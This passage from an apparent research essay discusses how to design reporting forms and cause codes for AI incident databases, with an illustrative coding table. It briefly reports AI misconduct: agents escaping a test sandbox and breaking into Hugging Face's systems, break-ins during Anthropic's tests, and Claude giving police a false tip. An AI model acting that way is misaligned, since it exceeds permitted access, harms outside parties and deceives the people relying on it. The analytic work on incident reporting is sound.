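A good form can prevent some coding errors. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template for reports to an outside body, such as a regulator. Reporters describe what the system "did or failed to do", under the instruction "Avoid causal explanations", and give suspected causes in a separate part.

As with the IMDRF codes, the description can stay the same when the explanation changes. The wording also allows for cases in which the system worked. However, reporters have to separate description from explanation, which people seldom do in ordinary speech. For example, "The chatbot misled him" contains a judgement about the chatbot and another about the man, even though it sounds like an observation.

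Other parts of the template assume a malfunction. It defines an incident's end date as the day the system was "restored to normal functioning", but a voice generator that makes a perfect clone for a fraudster never stopped functioning normally. The boxes for suspected causes include problems with data, the model and the deployment, user behaviour, and gaps in governance, but none is for a system that did its task well. The template does ask separately for the intended and actual use, so an analyst could often identify misuse.

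An earlier proposal has the same gap. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found no field for causes among the basic fields of AIID or the AIAAIC Repository and suggested adding one. But their list of causes, for sectors such as telecommunications and energy, is headed "Cause of failure", and all four options are errors or weaknesses.

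In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a form for reporting any flaw in an AI system, whether or not it has hurt anyone. They compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: has the flaw already caused harm, could someone with bad intent use it, and does it involve child sexual abuse material? If it does involve such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The answers to the first two questions determine which questions come next.

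The form has as many as 30 fields, but only six are compulsory. A form from MITRE, a US research organisation, has 53. A short form should bring in more reports, but many won't mention the cause. The question about bad intent doesn't supply that information, because it asks whether somebody *could* misuse the flaw. For a voice generator the answer would nearly always be yes, so the answers can't be used to count misuse.

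Some of the researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted doubted that reporters could know the "responsible factors". Someone who gets a dangerous answer from a chatbot can't see whether the training data or the company's hidden instructions produced it. It seems sensible to ask reporters mainly for what they saw, and to leave a coder who can gather more evidence to determine the cause.

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) makes a related separation for AI agents. It rates the evidence about who acted separately from the evidence about why, since logs can show who acted without showing why. It also records whether the agent broke a rule of the user, the developer or an outsider. This would help with the false tip in Philadelphia, where Claude broke no explicit rule of Anthropic's but did break the police's rule against false statements. However, it adds another judgement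 on which coders may disagree.

### One cause or several

A single main cause is easy to count because the shares add up to 100%, but somebody has to choose it. Where the codebook by Allmendinger and colleagues allows only one value, the coder picks the one that the source material "centres on". This rule is clear, but it makes the label depend on what interests journalists.

If coders can choose several causes, they lose less information but agree less often on the complete set. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) tested this with labels for how people responded to incidents, rather than for causes. A language model and two human annotators could each choose any number of labels. The model's labels overlapped 76% with one annotator's and 81% with the other's, but the complete sets were identical in only 48% and 55% of the 300 records.

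The solution is to treat each cause as a separate yes-or-no question and report, for example, that competent performance contributed to 40% of incidents and a misleading interface to 25%. Correcting these percentages then requires separate error rates for each cause. The percentages can add up to more than 100%, so a pie chart would misrepresent them.

The MIT AI Risk Repository suggests going further and scoring how relevant each category is to an incident. Unlike a yes-or-no label, a score can show that a cause was minor. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used a similar method for work tasks. A language model gave a task 0 if the incident report didn't mention it, and the top score of 3 if the task was both exposed to AI and part of what went wrong.

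But a low score for "misleading interface" could mean either that the interface certainly played a small part or that it possibly played a large one. The counts would also depend on the cutoff an analyst chose. The MIT team adds that language models tend to bunch their scores within a narrow part of the scale. A yes or no for each cause, with a separate mark for confidence, would probably be easier to interpret.

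### Evidence behind each label

Sidhu and colleagues' template lets reporters mark information as "known", "estimated" or "unknown", but mostly for dates, numbers of people and economic damage. A reporter can tick "unknown" as a cause but can't mark a suspected data problem as "estimated". Adding these marks to each cause would let analysts count with and without the doubtful causes, as they already can with the "known" and "potential" labels in one of AIID's taxonomies. The marks would need definitions, because coders may otherwise disagree about whether a cause is "known" or "estimated". "Known" could mean, for instance, that somebody with access to the system confirmed the cause.

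A schema for insurers in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) has one column for publicly available evidence and another for evidence still needed. The second column makes an "unknown" more useful because investigators can see from it what to ask for. Filling it in takes longer than ticking a box, and coders need some technical knowledge to do it well.

Allmendinger and colleagues require a quotation for each label, which makes labels quick to check. A label is void if its quotation doesn't appear in the source, and this rule should catch most facts that a model has invented. But a genuine quotation can fail to support the label. In one of their examples, a machine in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent in 2018, and 24 workers went to hospital. The label is "lack of capability or robustness", and the quotation says that the machine "accidentally punctured" the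 can, which doesn't establish whether the machine malfunctioned or somebody had put the can in the wrong place.

Better sources help more than better quotations do. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) notes that a headline can attribute a human mistake to an agent, so language models checked each record against the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own analysis or a victim's account. The models corrected 76 records and found two that the source contradicted. Many incidents have no such source, so requiring one would exclude them from a database.

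### Revisions and second coders

Sidhu and colleagues' template marks each report as initial, follow-up or final and uses a shared number to link reports on the same incident. A company can therefore report quickly and change the recorded cause later, as Anthropic did after the break-ins during its tests. But the latest year will always have the most provisional cause codes. If investigations tend to move incidents from "use error" to "malfunction", use errors will seem to be increasing every year simply because the recent investigations are unfinished.

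When coders revise an incident's cause code, a database can keep the old code and its date instead of overwriting it. Analysts can then compare incidents from different years using the code each incident had 12 months after it was first reported.

Having two coders label each incident independently shows where the instructions are unclear. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, models from Anthropic and Google labelled each incident separately, and a model from OpenAI settled the 134 incidents on which they disagreed. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.88 for the label about the adversary but only 0.65 for the label about the agent's decision, which is more closely related to cause.

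Having two people code each record independently roughly doubles the work, so many projects do it only for a sample. That is enough to estimate how often coders agree, but it leaves mistakes in the remaining records uncorrected.

### An illustrative record

The table combines several of these fields. The fraud is the Crosetto case, the break-in is the one at Hugging Face, and the misdiagnosis is invented. K means known, E estimated and U unknown from public reports.

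| Field | Deepfake fraud | Misdiagnosis accepted by a doctor | Agents in a real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Callers used an imitation of a minister's voice, and a businessman paid nearly €1 million (K) | Software marked a scan as clear, a doctor agreed, and another hospital found a tumour five months later (K) | OpenAI's agents left their test and got into Hugging Face's systems (K) |
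| Intended use | U, because nobody has named the generator | Helping doctors read scans (K) | Attacking test software through one specified weakness (K) |
| Actual use | Impersonation (K) | As intended (K) | Attacking another company (K) |
| Did the system do what its user asked? | Yes (E) | No (K) | No, though it was skilful at something else (K) |
| Should it have refused or stopped? | Yes, but whether it had safeguards is U | U | Yes (K) |
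| Competent performance contributed | Yes (E) | No (E) | Yes (K) |
| Malfunction contributed | U | Yes (K) | Isolation failed (K) |
| Use error contributed | No (E) | U | No (E) |
| Misleading interface or information contributed | U | U | Agents misjudged how the test was scored (E) |
| Evidence still needed | The generator's name and the provider's records | The doctor's screen and the order in which the doctor saw the scan and the result | Reruns of the main model and a review of OpenAI's safeguards |
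| Status | Provisional | Provisional | Revised after an outside investigation |

A full record would add a quotation for each label, the date of each code and the second coder's answers.

The most important missing detail is the name of the voice generator, because the remedy for the fraud depends on it. In the misdiagnosis case, "malfunction" means the software failed at its task, whether or not a single miss breached its specification. A news story would probably report that the doctor agreed with the software, but not whether the doctor had looked at the scan first. If the doctor saw only the word "clear", the hospital might need to change the order of the steps. If the doctor studied the scan and missed the tumour too, changing the screen might not have helped.

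The break-in is the best documented of the three, but its entry for misleading information is debatable because the agents were not users in the ordinary sense. Another coder might classify their mistake about the scoring as a malfunction.

If each incident had only one label, the misdiagnosis and the break-in could both be recorded as "malfunction". The separate fields show that a more skilful system would help only with the misdiagnosis.

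This record is an illustration, and nobody has tested it or any other scheme that combines these fields. A first test could have several people code the same 200 incidents and measure their agreement on each field. A harder but more useful test would check early codes against the findings of later full investigations.

### Are causes too entangled to code?

Some people will object to sorting AI incidents by cause, because the incidents don't have separate causes. Kumar and colleagues write that agent failures are "system failures", in which a model's behaviour combines with its credentials, tools, instructions and the content it reads. The break-in at Hugging Face needed skilful agents, an impossible test, weak isolation and poor monitoring, so it would be meaningless to say that the agents were 40% of the cause.

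This is a good argument against percentages and against a single main cause, but a weaker one against recording several causes. *AUDITA* (2026) draws on a small collection of industrial accidents, and in every accident with more than one failure, the failures did harm in combination. If all the failures were necessary, preventing any one would have prevented the accident, so people can look for the easiest one to prevent without first deciding which was most important.

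Causes are harder to record when either of two would have been enough to produce the harm. *AUDITA* found no such cases in its accident collection and took its examples from legal and theoretical writing. They may be more common with AI, because a fraudster who can't use one voice generator can often use another. A coder might conclude that the generator wasn't a cause because the fraud would have happened without it. The coder should still record that the generator produced the voice and that substitutes were available, so that a regulator knows restricting one provider might achieve little.

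Some evidence also suggests that people can agree on causes when they have good records. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers classified 156 incidents at a service that runs AI models. They first tested a rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents and revised it. When they later independently coded 31 incidents again, their agreement (kappa) was 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.00.

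The engineers' task was easier than coding news stories. They chose among only four broad causes, such as infrastructure failures and wrong model settings. Every incident was a failure of some kind, so they never had to decide whether a system that worked had done harm. But production incidents also involve software, hardware and people acting together, and this did not stop the engineers from agreeing.

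The cause of some incidents will remain unknown however well the reporting form is designed, for example when a company has deleted the logs and withdrawn the model. "Unknown" is the right entry for these incidents. A database with many unknowns can still be useful if it records what evidence was missing, because regulators could then require companies to keep that evidence.
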